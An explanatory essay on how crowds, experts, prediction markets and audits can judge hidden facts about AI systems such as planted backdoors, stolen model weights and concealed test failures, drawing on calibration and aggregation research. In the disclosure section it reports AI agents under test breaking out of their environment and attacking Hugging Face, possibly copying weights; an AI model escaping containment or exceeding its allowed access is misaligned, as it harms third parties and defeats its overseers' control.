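# Judging hidden present facts about AI systems: crowds, experts and audits

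## How does judging a hidden fact differ from forecasting an event?

Forecasting research studies how well people put probabilities on things they do not yet know. An organiser asks a question about the future, such as who will win an election, and collects probabilities from many people. After settlement, when someone officially answers the question, the organiser scores each person against what happened. The method has a respectable record. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years in a tournament for a US intelligence research agency. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

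Some questions about artificial intelligence (AI) resemble these but concern the present. A model may contain a backdoor, which is behaviour someone has planted that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A thief may have copied a laboratory's model weights, the numbers learned in training, which allow anyone with a copy to run the model. Or a laboratory may have watched its model fail badly in a test and told nobody. These are hidden present facts, which are already settled but unknown to the people who must judge them, usually because someone conceals them. Each has a closely related question about the future.

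| Hidden present fact | Future event | Who may already know the hidden fact |
|---|---|---|
| This model has a backdoor | An attacker will plant a backdoor in a major model next year | Whoever planted it |
| Someone has stolen this laboratory's weights | Someone will steal a laboratory's weights next year | The thief, perhaps the laboratory |
| This laboratory saw a serious failure and kept quiet | The laboratory's next model will fail a safety test | The staff who saw it |

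An election settles itself on the night. A backdoor can sit in a model for years without anyone outside learning of it, and the calendar does nothing to bring the answer nearer. That matters more than it may seem, because time does much of a forecaster's work. Moore and colleagues' forecasters grew more accurate as a question's closing date approached, partly because a deadline that draws near with nothing happening is itself evidence. A quiet month says little about a backdoor whose owner has no wish to use it yet. (Asking whether somebody will *find* the backdoor by December brings the deadline back, but that is a forecast about discovery.)

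The two tasks also differ in whether the decisive evidence exists yet. Before an election it does not, because people have not voted. If a model's weights have been stolen, the evidence already exists in server logs and on the thief's disks, but most people who want to know cannot see it. Intelligence analysts have terms for this difference. *Testimony of Joseph Nye* contrasts mysteries with secrets, which are things one can steal, such as the size of a warhead on the SS-20, a Soviet missile. Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles* distinguishes puzzles, which have an answer even when the solver cannot find it, from mysteries, whose answer depends on the future interaction of many factors.

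Barack Obama faced both kinds of question in April 2011, when he had to decide whether to attack a compound in Pakistan where intelligence officers suspected that Osama bin Laden was living. Fox and Ülkümen (2011) analyze the decision in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*. Whether bin Laden was there was already settled before the raid, though Obama didn't know the answer and later called it "a 55/45 situation". Whether the raid would succeed was not yet settled, because machines and soldiers perform differently from one night to the next. The man in the compound also had good reason to control what an observer could see. The biggest difference from forecasting an election is that evidence about a hidden fact has often passed through someone who prefers one conclusion before it reaches outsiders.

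Some hidden present facts are merely unmeasured, though, and nobody is concealing them. Suppose nobody has tested whether a certain model can find a certain kind of software flaw. The model's weights already determine the answer, but no insider (a person who knows the fact, or part of it, through work or position) is withholding it, and anyone with the model could run the test. Once the laboratory runs the test and keeps the result secret, the fact becomes concealed, and outsiders should start to wonder why they have heard nothing. The three running examples are all concealed facts, but the laboratory's role in them varies. It knows about an unreported failure and conceals it, but it may know as little about a backdoor as outsiders do.

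People who want an answer can turn to a crowd, an outside expert or an audit. A crowd is many people whose separate judgments are combined by averaging, voting or market prices. An outside expert is a specialist who judges from public evidence, without access to the laboratory's systems or records. An audit is a direct examination of the model, its training data or the laboratory's records by people with access to them. Crowds and outside experts weigh evidence that is already public, while an audit adds new evidence. How much a clean audit result proves depends on the audit's error rates.

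### Putting a number on something already true or false

A probability for a hidden fact, such as a 30% chance that a backdoor exists, has to be read as a degree of belief, because the backdoor is either there or not. Probability has been applied to such questions almost from the start. Fox and Ülkümen recall that Pascal and Fermat began with games of chance, and that Pascal soon afterwards framed belief in God as a wager on a matter that is either so or not so. Frequentist statisticians still define probability as how often something would happen over many repetitions, while Bayesians treat it as a measure of how strongly a person's evidence supports a claim. Only the Bayesian reading gives "55/45" a meaning for one compound on one day.

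A degree of belief can still be scored for accuracy once the truth is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in a weather journal in 1950. It is (*f* − *o*)² averaged over all the questions, where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a probability of 0.8 that a model has a backdoor scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't.

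Suppose that three of ten models have backdoors. Anna gives every model a probability of 0.3, and her average score is 0.21. She has perfect calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims given those probabilities are true, because 30% of the models have backdoors. But her identical ratings don't help anyone decide which model to inspect. Ben gives 0.9 to four models, including all three with backdoors, and 0.1 to the other six. His calibration is worse, because 75% of the models he rated 0.9 and none of those he rated 0.1 have backdoors. But he has discrimination, which means that his probabilities separate the true cases from the false ones. His average score is 0.09.

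The two qualities fit into one formula, which Allan Murphy published in 1973 and which Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, use in their analysis:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − discrimination

Outcome variance depends only on how common the fact is, so it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both judges. Anna's calibration error and discrimination are both zero, so her score is also 0.21. Ben's score is 0.21 plus 0.015 for calibration error minus 0.135 for discrimination, which equals 0.09.

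The 30% in this example is a base rate, the share of comparable cases in which the fact is true. To account for evidence about a particular case, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds implied by the base rate by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose that thieves have taken the weights of 2 in every 100 comparable laboratories, and that outsiders notice a sudden change of all staff passwords at 60% of the robbed laboratories and 6% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 10, so noticing such a change raises the odds of theft from 2:98 to 20:98. The probability rises from 2% to about 17%, which means theft is still unlikely.

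Concealment weakens the evidence by changing the likelihood ratio. If robbed laboratories learn to change their passwords quietly, so that outsiders notice the change at only 12% of them, noticing one raises the probability of a robbery from 2% to about 4%. Noticing no change lowers it to 1.9%, whereas without concealment it would have fallen to about 0.9%. Outsiders seldom know whether robbed laboratories are hiding their password changes.

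People find base rates hard to use even without an adversary. According to Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of an early 1980s project for the US Office of Naval Research, people in earlier experiments ignored base rates entirely once they had even flimsy details about the particular case. Fox and Ülkümen cite later experiments in which people neglected base rates less when the experimenter presented the problem as one of a repeating series or told them to think like statisticians. People asked only about one named laboratory get neither of these prompts.

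### Knowable facts and random events

Fox and Ülkümen call the two sources of doubt in Obama's decision epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge about something knowable in principle, and aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. They use these terms to describe how people see a problem, and they think people see most problems as a mixture of the two.

People respond differently to hidden facts and future events from an early age. In an experiment that Fox and Ülkümen describe, children aged four to six had to catch a block that would come through either an orange or a green door, depending on its colour. When the experimenter had not yet drawn the block from the bag, most children put a tray under each door. When the experimenter had drawn it but kept it hidden, most put a tray under only one door, although they knew no more about its colour. Similarly, adults would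 rather guess the roll of a die, the sex of a child or the result of a soccer match before the event than after it.

Another experiment in the same review, which comes closer to concealment, asked participants to guess where a target was. They were more likely to keep choosing the option with the best odds if they believed the target was placed at random than if they believed someone with a reason to deceive them had placed it. Fox and Ülkümen interpret departures from the best odds as a search for patterns. If they are right, people are more likely to look for patterns when they think they face an opponent.

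Tannenbaum and colleagues tested how the distinction affects the probabilities people give. They began with 75 basketball fans. One group read that the Chicago Bulls would play the Detroit Pistons on March 21 and gave the probability of a Bulls win. The other group read that the teams would play on three dates, including March 21, and gave the probability that the Bulls would win the March 21 game. The first group's average was 0.72 and the second's was 0.63, so the reminder that the game was one of several moved the average toward one half. The averages for the Grizzlies against the Clippers hardly differed (0.61 and 0.60), but in all three pairings the fans judged, individual answers were further from one half when the game was presented alone.

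Four larger studies followed.

In the first study, 150 college basketball fans gave probabilities for 28 tournament games, then rated how knowable or random the outcomes were on a seven-point scale. Each extra point toward "knowable" was associated with probabilities 3.7 percentage points further from 50%. The second study recruited 205 people online and covered twelve topics. Participants rated the sizes of oceans and American states as the most knowable and sports results as the least. The correlation between a topic's average rating and how extreme the answers were was 0.91. For the oceans question, 43% of answers were exactly 0 or 1, compared with 2% for baseball.

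Because subjects differ in many ways, the third study asked only about the weather. Its 199 participants judged which of two American cities had been warmer the previous year, either on average or on one arbitrary day. Answers about the yearly average were 4.8 points more extreme than answers about a single day. In the fourth study, 100 students first predicted a series of Xs and Os. Some were told to find the pattern, and others were told that a computer was generating the letters at random. All of them then judged future temperatures, and the pattern-seekers' probabilities were 2.9 points more extreme. This last result is the least certain, because the two groups' overall ratings of how knowable the weather was did not differ reliably.

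Tannenbaum and colleagues attribute the effect to how people turn evidence into a probability. They model the odds a person states as the ratio of the evidence for the two sides, raised to a power *k*. In the city study, *k* was about 2.17 for yearly averages and 1.53 for single days. So if one city strikes someone as twice as warm as another, the model converts that same impression into a probability of about 0.82 for the yearly average and 0.74 for the single day.

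Tannenbaum and colleagues found that people who saw a question as knowable gave bolder answers, but they did not pick the right side more often, and their overall Brier scores were not reliably different. Their answers were less well calibrated but discriminated better. In the study of twelve subjects, the quarter of answers with the highest "knowable" ratings had a calibration error of 0.020 and discrimination of 0.059, against 0.006 and 0.025 for the lowest quarter. Boldness helped on easy questions, where people tend to be too timid, and hurt on hard ones.

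### Trivia against tomorrow's games

Ronis and Yates (1987), in *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, compared confidence about existing facts with confidence about future events by having the same people answer general-knowledge questions and predict basketball games. The participants chose correctly more often on the general-knowledge questions and had better overall probability scores, but they were also more overconfident and worse calibrated on those questions. According to Tannenbaum and colleagues, they claimed complete certainty on 25% of the general-knowledge questions and only 1.3% of the games.

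Researchers disagree about whether people are more confident about general knowledge than about future events. Harder questions generally produce more overconfidence, so a fair comparison has to match the two kinds of question for difficulty. Baruch Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor did this in three experiments in 1982. They collected predictions about elections, sporting contests and other events of the coming month, waited for the results, and compared the answers with earlier responses to factual questions of similar difficulty. They found "almost no difference whatsoever", according to Perceptronics' report on the work. Fox and Ülkümen nonetheless list this work among the studies in which people were more confident about general knowledge. The data partly support their reading, because a somewhat larger share of people never claimed complete certainty about future events than about facts.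 But the difference was modest, and Fischhoff and MacGregor concluded that the same mental processes produce both kinds of confidence.

Difficulty cannot explain Ronis and Yates's result, since their factual questions were the easier ones and should have produced less overconfidence. A question's tense probably matters little in itself. Tannenbaum and colleagues' city study supports this. The yearly average and the single day were both in the past and fully settled, yet people treated them differently depending on how much chance they saw in each.

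### Carrying the finding over to AI

Whether a model has a backdoor is already settled, like which of two oceans is larger. If people see it that way, we should expect them to give more extreme probabilities than they would for a future event with equally strong evidence. They should separate suspicious models from clean ones more sharply, but also be wrong more often when they are nearly sure. In the experiments, giving more extreme probabilities did harm on hard questions, and these questions are hard for outsiders. Concealment makes that harm more likely. People trust their impressions more when they feel that the truth can be known. A thief can know that a model's weights were stolen, but an outsider's impression may rest on whatever the thief or the laboratory let slip.

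A competing prediction is that laypeople may cluster around 50% on a question about stolen weights, while specialists give answers closer to 0% or 100%. People who feel ignorant tend to answer 50%, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found tentative signs that seeing a question as knowable most affects people who feel they know the subject. Answering 50% scores poorly when the fact is rare. With a base rate of 2%, answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25, while answering 2% every time gives about 0.02.

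Applying these findings to hidden facts about AI systems is extrapolation. The participants were sports fans, students and online workers, and nobody was trying to mislead them except in the guessing game with a deceiver. Suspecting an opponent might make people more cautious, or it might lead them to see patterns that are not there. The experiments also don't show whether AI specialists think of a backdoor as a fact about one model or think of the model as a draw from a population in which some fraction are bad. The good calibration in the geopolitical tournament is weak evidence that people would be well calibrated about hidden facts, because it came with conditions that hidden facts often lack. The organisers picked questions with unambiguous answers, generally due within a year, and the forecasters saw their scores as questions closed. Even under those conditions, forecasts made with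 complete certainty came true only 84% of the time.

Researchers could easily repeat the basketball demonstration with models in which they had planted backdoors themselves. One group would judge a single model, and another would judge the same model after reading that it was one of twenty. If the second group's answers were less extreme, as the basketball fans' were, the effect would extend to judgments about backdoors, and question writers would have a simple way to reduce overconfidence.

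## What does a question about discovery by a date measure?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part on July 21. It remained unclear whether the agents had also copied any of OpenAI's own model weights to an outside machine. The newsletter essay *…but have the weights left the server?* asked OpenAI to demonstrate that they had not. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities and are scored on them, considered a slightly different question. *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...* asks whether anyone will confirm such a copy by the end of the year. Fourteen forecasters together put the chance at 7%.

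A disclosure question is about whether a fact will be found or confirmed by a date, not whether it is true. Platforms prefer this wording because they eventually have to settle the question with an answer that everyone can check. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if something happens, so a contract that pays $1 and costs 3 cents implies a probability of about 3%. Traders who lose money at settlement will look for a reason to object. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) say in *Prediction Markets* that contracts must be clear and "easily adjudicated", which is why traders in 2003 could bet on whether inspectors would find banned weapons in Iraq by a given month but not on whether the weapons existed.

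The change of wording solves the organiser's problem and creates one for the reader, who usually wants to know about the fact.

### From the price back to the fact

A confirmation can come about in two ways. Either the fact is true and someone finds and publishes it in time, or it is false and someone confirms it by mistake. The two cannot both happen, so their probabilities add:

P(confirmation) = P(fact) × P(found and published, given the fact) + P(no fact) × P(false confirmation)

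Suppose there is a 10% chance that a thief has copied a laboratory's model weights, and a 30% chance that such a theft would be confirmed by the deadline. If there are no false confirmations, the probability of confirmation by the deadline is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%. A well-informed market would then price a contract that pays $1 on confirmation at 3 cents. Someone who read that price as the chance of theft would underestimate that chance by a factor of more than three, even though the traders had made no mistake.

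Getting back to the 10% takes two more estimates, the chance that a real theft would come out (*d*) and the chance of a false confirmation (*e*):

P(fact) = (P(confirmation) − *e*) / (*d* − *e*)

If *e* is zero, a price of 3% implies a 5% chance of theft when *d* is 60% and a 30% chance when *d* is 10%. Even rare false confirmations, which could come from a thief's boast or a misread server log, can change this estimate substantially. When *d* is 30%, raising *e* from zero to 1% lowers the implied chance of theft from 10% to about 7%, and if *e* is 3%, the price is no evidence of theft.

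It helps to split *d* into finding and publishing, since different things determine them. A laboratory that would detect half of all thefts by the deadline and announce 60% of those it detected has a *d* of 30%. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13 and that Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. Finding took OpenAI longer than publishing. It found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on July 20, and said so publicly the next day. That is some reason to expect OpenAI to announce a weight theft it knew about. The case gives less reason to expect OpenAI to detect one, because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its own systems, and there might be no second company to notice a quiet copy of the weights. If a forecaster thinks a copy would have a 70% chance of becoming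 public before 2027, Metaculus' 7% implies a 10% chance that the agents took weights. If the forecaster puts the chance of it becoming public at 20%, the same 7% implies a 35% chance.

Moving the deadline also changes the price. If three more years would raise *d* from 30% to 60%, the contract's price rises from 3% to 6%, even though the chance that a theft has occurred is the same. Comparing contracts with different deadlines therefore shows how soon traders expect a theft to be discovered, but not how likely they think it is that one has occurred.

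Dividing by a small number also magnifies any error in the price, and markets tend to be least reliable when prices are low. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a contract on TradeSports, a betting exchange, that would pay $100 if the S&P 500 share index finished 2003 below 600. In July 2003 they found traders offering to buy it at $5 and sell it at $8, while prices on the much larger options market in Chicago implied a value of about $1. If a theft contract priced at 3% should have been priced at 1%, the chance of theft calculated from the price falls from 10% to about 3%.

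Even without an estimate of *d*, the price of a disclosure question is a lower bound on the probability of the fact when false confirmations are negligible, because *d* cannot exceed 100%.

### Perfect scores and missed thefts

Imagine asking the same disclosure question about 100 laboratories, with the rates from the example above.

| | Confirmed by the deadline: settles "yes" | Not confirmed: settles "no" | Total |
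|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stolen | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Weights not stolen | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

The questions about seven robbed laboratories settle as "no", just like those about the 90 that nobody robbed. Suppose a forecaster named Clara hears from friends in the press offices that three laboratories are about to announce a theft. She gives those three 100% and the rest 0%. Another forecaster, David, knows which ten laboratories were robbed, and gives those ten 100% and the rest 0%.

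Clara's Brier score on the settled questions is 0, which is perfect, and David's is 0.07. If they were scored on whether the thefts happened, David would get 0 and Clara 0.07. On the settled questions, David also does worse than a colleague who knows nothing about any particular laboratory and answers 3% every time. The colleague is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.029. If David instead answers the question the platform asked and gives each of his ten laboratories 30%, his score improves to 0.021. His complete knowledge of the thefts then gives him a score only 0.008 better than the colleague's.

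A good record on disclosure questions is therefore evidence of skill at predicting disclosures. Some of that skill may come from knowing whether a theft happened, since a theft that never happened will rarely be announced, but the score alone doesn't show how much. Asking more questions doesn't reduce the problem. A thousand laboratories with the same rates would have 70 hidden thefts, and anyone who answered "no" would be scored as correct on all of them.

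Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) was about a language model from Meta. Fifty-seven forecasters gave a 1% chance that a leak or hack would make the weights public before 2023. The question settled "no", and the crowd earned a good score. It would still have settled "no" if a thief had copied the weights and kept them private. The question got a sensible answer about public availability, but the result isn't evidence that forecasters can tell whether someone has stolen a model.

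### Who has to confirm it

A question can fail to settle as "yes" even when everyone has heard about the event, if the required source does not confirm it. Fortnow (2006) describes an example in *A Predictions Markets Mess*. In 2006 TradeSports offered a contract that would pay if North Korea launched a test missile that left its airspace by July 31. North Korea fired test missiles on July 4, but the contract's terms required the US Department of Defense (DoD) to verify that they had left North Korean airspace. TradeSports could not get that verification, so the contract paid nothing, and people who had correctly predicted a launch lost money. Fortnow, a computer scientist, concluded that such contracts no longer predict whether a launch occurs, "just whether the DoD would acknowledge it".

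In terms of the formula, the launch was almost certain and *d* was zero, because only one organisation's statement could settle the contract. That organisation had no obvious stake in the contract, but when the question is whether a laboratory has hidden something, the natural source to name is often the laboratory itself, which does have a stake in the answer.

A reader who commented on Fortnow's post thought that the mistake was naming a single source in advance, and that the exchange should have used whatever information it found convincing. A narrow rule can settle a bet against the plain facts, but a judge with that much discretion can end up answering a different question. A second reader described betting with a bookmaker, Sportsbook, that Karl Rove, an adviser to President George W. Bush, would not resign or be fired by November 15, 2005. Rove was still in the job when the date passed,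 but Sportsbook withheld the winnings because he was "still under investigation", which had nothing to do with the terms of the bet. It paid only after Rove's lawyer indicated that the prosecutor would bring no charges.

Exchanges now often try for something in between, such as "a consensus of credible reporting". Such wording still leaves room for argument. *Mantic Monday*, a column in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power. The contract also covered his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which an obstinate trader could argue includes being stuck in an elevator for half an hour. Concealment adds another difficulty, since ten newspapers may agree only because they all rely on the same leak or denial.

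### The wording of real questions about AI secrets

Much of the experimenting happens on Manifold, an exchange where most trading uses play money. Wolfers and Zitzewitz had noticed that play-money exchanges were freer to try loosely worded contracts. Manifold's users have written both strict disclosure questions and direct questions about hidden facts.

Manifold's question *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...* resolves YES only if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic itself discloses a cyberattack in which it believes the attackers stole the weights of a proprietary model. An announcement by an intelligence agency would not be enough. The attack must also have happened after the question opened, which excludes any theft that was already hidden on that day. Much of the market price therefore reflects the chance of a new theft.

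In May 2026 the price was 41%. If false announcements are negligible, that price makes sense only if traders think at least 41% of thefts would lead to an announcement in time. If only 30% did, as assumed earlier, the implied chance of theft would be an impossible 137%. Traders may have been very confident that companies would disclose thefts, but I suspect some were instead answering "will someone steal a model?" The comments give some support for this. One automated trader counted three hurdles (a successful attack, the loss of weights and not just other data, and a public announcement) and estimated 25%. What appears to be the same trader, judging by the size of its holdings, later lowered the estimate to 18%. But it now listed a government's attribution of a theft among the things that would change its estimate, even though the rules require disclosure by a company.

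Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a...* has much longer rules. A single government source can suffice, while a company's or security firm's statement needs support from a major news outlet. An explicit denial by the victim "weighs heavily" against settling "yes". The victim may well be the best-informed party, which argues for listening to it, but it may also have customers and investors to reassure. A laboratory that discovered a theft and lied about it could push the question toward "no". (Only three people had traded, so the price of 50% tells us nothing.)

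Other question writers try to avoid counting silence as "no". Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* is worded as a question of fact about the number of learned values in an OpenAI model, but its creator told traders that it "resolves on reporting" and that whoever did the reporting would decide how to count. The number must come from OpenAI, Microsoft or people who have worked for them, though a journalist may pass it on. The creator also suggested that the question would be voided and all bets returned if nothing came out by 2030.

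That last provision changes what the 93% price means. If traders get their stakes back when nothing comes out, they only need to consider the cases in which the size becomes public. The price is then the probability that GPT-5 is that large, given that its size becomes public. This equals the plain probability only if a large size and a small one are equally likely to come out. If a size above a trillion were twice as likely to become public as a smaller one, a price of 93% would correspond to a plain probability of 87%. If it were half as likely, the plain probability would be 96%. Those errors are small next to the factor of three in the theft example, so voiding is much the better design for a reader who cares about the fact.

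But a void question gives nobody a score, and traders may have money tied up for years. On a related question about GPT-5's size, a Manifold trader asked whether it was right to assume "this will never resolve". Metaculus has a similar category, "ambiguous". In *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released), in billions* (2020), 110 forecasters arrived at a median of about 3.6 trillion, and the question settled as ambiguous in January 2023, before GPT-4 came out.

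Leaving out the rules for settling a question doesn't remove the problem of confirmation. Manifold's *Is GPT-4 a mixture of experts?* was directly about the model's design, whether it uses only some of its parts for each input, and gave no criteria. Its creator reopened trading because OpenAI had confirmed nothing, and the question later settled "yes" on what one trader called "a hint". Another trader had made only a "symbolic bet" against, thinking the question might never settle. Traders therefore had to guess both GPT-4's design and how much evidence the creator would want.

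How much the wording matters depends on the secret. In spring 2024 an anonymous model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on a website where people compare AI systems. *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* (Willison, 2024) notes that an error message revealed its maker within days. Developers often identify their anonymous models eventually because they want to sell the finished product. *Pony Alpha* (2026) and *Hunter Alpha*, two listings on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, now identify those models as early versions of GLM-5 and MiMo-V2-Pro. For secrets like these, *d* is close to 100%, and a disclosure question with a reasonable deadline measures nearly the same thing as a question about the fact.

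Questions about gpt2-chatbot's design were harder to settle. On Manifold's *What is true about gpt2-chatbot?*, traders argued over whether a denial by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was enough to rule out one answer. The creator put off several decisions, saying "deferring resolution is always a good idea", and the creator's account eventually disappeared from the site with answers about the model's size and design still open. Manifold's *What made gpt2-chatbot smarter (than GPT4)?* was to be settled by "public opinion" if OpenAI published too little. That rule guarantees a resolution, but it rewards traders for guessing what other people will believe.

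Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first by...* has a neater solution. It covers dangerous capabilities in both released and unreleased models, and includes a separate answer that wins if no such model is publicly known by 2030. Traders can therefore bet that the public still won't know, and the question is sure to settle. For a suspected theft, the same design would offer "confirmed", "credibly ruled out" and "still unknown". A high price on "still unknown" would at least give readers a reason not to treat a low price on "confirmed" as evidence that no theft occurred.

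## What can a crowd or a market learn about a secret?

A crowd can only contribute what its members know or can work out. If a thousand people judge whether a thief has copied a laboratory's model weights, most will have read the same press statement and the same few articles, but one may work at the laboratory. In an average, that employee's answer counts for a thousandth of the result, while a market lets the employee bet as much as their savings allow. Both methods work poorly when people's mistakes have a common source, which tends to happen when someone is concealing the facts.

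### Independent and shared mistakes

Suppose a laboratory saw 40 serious failures while testing a model and never published the number. Outsiders try to estimate it, and are typically off by 20. If their errors are independent, high guesses offset low ones when the estimates are averaged. If each person's error has a variance of σ² (the average squared error), the average of *n* estimates has a variance of σ²/*n*. With 1,000 people, the typical error falls from 20 failures to about 0.6.

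Shared mistakes do not cancel. The correlation between two people's errors, ρ, is 0 if one person's error is no guide to the other's and 1 if they always err together. To get the variance of the average, add *n* individual variances of σ² to *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each pairing of a person with someone else, and divide by *n*²:

Variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

The second term in the brackets shrinks as more people join, but the first does not change. With 1,000 judges and a correlation of 0.5, the sum in the brackets is 0.5005, so the average is typically off by about 14 failures. Two judges with independent errors would be about as accurate, since their sum is 0.5. The table gives the number of independent judges that would match crowds of different sizes.

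| Size of crowd | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) described this limit in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. However many judges take part, together they provide no more information than 1/ρ independent judges would.

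Outsiders judging a concealed fact are likely to make highly correlated errors, because whoever is hiding it also influences most of the evidence they see. The fourteen Metaculus forecasters who considered whether OpenAI's agents had copied its weights had little evidence beyond the companies' own accounts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, their combined forecast was about as informative as that of 1.2 independent forecasters. Markets have the same weakness. Wolfers and Zitzewitz expect them to do poorly when public information is "selective, inaccurate, or misleading", citing the market on Iraqi weapons, where traders were wrong along with the general public.

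One person with a separate source can improve a crowd's estimate more than many additional readers of the same material. Suppose the crowd of 1,000 with a correlation of 0.5 is joined by one judge who is no more accurate than the others but whose errors are unrelated to theirs. Giving that judge a third of the total weight cuts the variance from 0.50σ² to 0.33σ², whereas adding a million more people who have read the same articles would leave it at about 0.50σ². A plain average would give the new judge almost no weight, and an organiser can only assign better weights by knowing whose errors are independent. Learning that normally requires earlier questions with known answers, which are hard to collect when the subject is secrets.

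### Pushing the average away from 50%

Averages of probabilities also tend to be too close to 50%, even when the individual probabilities are not. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two explanations in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near either end pull the average toward the middle. Forecasters also keep their estimates closer to 50% because they know they lack some information, even though others in the group may have it. The usual correction is extremising, which moves the average away from 50%, for instance by raising its odds to a power greater than one.

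Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a backdoor, and three people each find a different clue that is three times as likely to appear if the model has a backdoor as if it doesn't. Each person gives a probability of 75%, so the average is also 75%. But if the clues are independent, together they raise the odds to 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. If all three people found the same clue, 75% is correct, and extremising the average to 96% would count that clue three times.

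The three stated probabilities are identical in both situations, so the organiser can't use them to tell which situation applies. Extremising improves the expected Brier score from 0.080 to 0.034 when the forecasters have separate clues, but worsens it from 0.188 to 0.233 when they share one clue. Organisers usually choose how far to extremise by checking what would have worked on earlier questions. A setting that suited elections, where forecasters follow different polls and regions, could easily be too strong for a suspected theft that all the forecasters have read about in the same blog post.

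Extremising can also push the average the wrong way when a fact is rare. Suppose thieves have robbed 2% of comparable laboratories, and two investigators with separate clues each put the chance for one laboratory at 10%. Both have found evidence of a theft. Squaring the odds of their average, which is the standard kind of extremising, gives about 1.2%, below the 2% base rate. Combining the two clues with Bayes' rule gives about 38%. The average should move away from the base rate. Moving it away from 50%, as standard extremising does, makes sense only when the fact is true about half the time.

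### Facts that only one member knows

Discussion ought to help, since one person's clue could then reach everyone. Psychologists have tested this with hidden profiles, problems in which the group's combined facts favour one option but the facts each member starts with favour another. In the study that began this research, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member read the full description, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate, who had eight good qualities and four bad ones.

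In other groups, the same facts were divided among the members. Each member read about all four of the best candidate's bad qualities but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. Together they still knew all eight good qualities and only needed to mention them. Just 24% of these groups chose the best candidate.

Part of the explanation is that a widely known fact has more chances to come up. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information in the Hidden Profile Paradigm*, also found that people often kept their first preference even after receiving all the facts. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in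 Group Decision Making* and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the information.

A laboratory's staff might hold evidence of a theft in the same way. A security engineer has seen an odd login, someone on another team has seen an unexplained data transfer, and each observation could have an innocent explanation. Employees would probably share less of what they know than the students did, because employees have signed confidentiality agreements and the students had no reason to keep quiet.

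A market removes the need to persuade anyone. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a Siemens experiment in which employees traded on whether the firm would finish a software project on time. Prices indicated that it would certainly be late, while the firm's planning tools still suggested it could meet the deadline. Markets at Siemens and Hewlett-Packard did strikingly well with only 20 to 60 traders, although both firms had to subsidise trading to attract participants. At Siemens, the deadline would settle the question whether or not management liked the answer. A laboratory could run a similar market on whether it has hidden a failure, but the managers who would have to approve the market might be the ones hiding the failure.

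### How a trade moves a price

Public exchanges can draw on insiders' knowledge without the company's permission. The mechanism is easiest to see with a dealer who quotes prices without knowing who is placing each order. The model below simplifies one from *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006).

A contract pays $1 if someone confirms a weight theft by December, and a dealer initially puts the chance at 10%. One trader in five knows whether a confirmation is coming and bets accordingly. The rest know nothing and are equally likely to buy or sell. If a confirmation is coming, 60% of orders will be to buy (the 20% from insiders plus half of the other 80%). If not, only 40% will be. Each purchase therefore multiplies the dealer's odds of a confirmation by 1.5. The dealer's estimate rises from 10% to 14% after one purchase and to 74% after eight in a row,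 even if no buyer explains why.

The dealer also has to avoid losing money to the insiders, and does so by charging buyers 14 cents and paying sellers only 7 cents. An ordinary trader who thinks the contract is worth 10 cents would expect to lose money at either price. If four traders in five were insiders, the dealer would have to charge 50 cents and pay 1 cent. Ordinary traders would leave, so the remaining orders would be even more likely to come from insiders, and the gap would widen until trading stopped. The same thing can happen without a dealer. If everyone is rational and trades only for profit, an offer to sell a contract at 10 cents is a reason to suspect that it is worth less, so nobody accepts. Economists call this the no-trade theorem.

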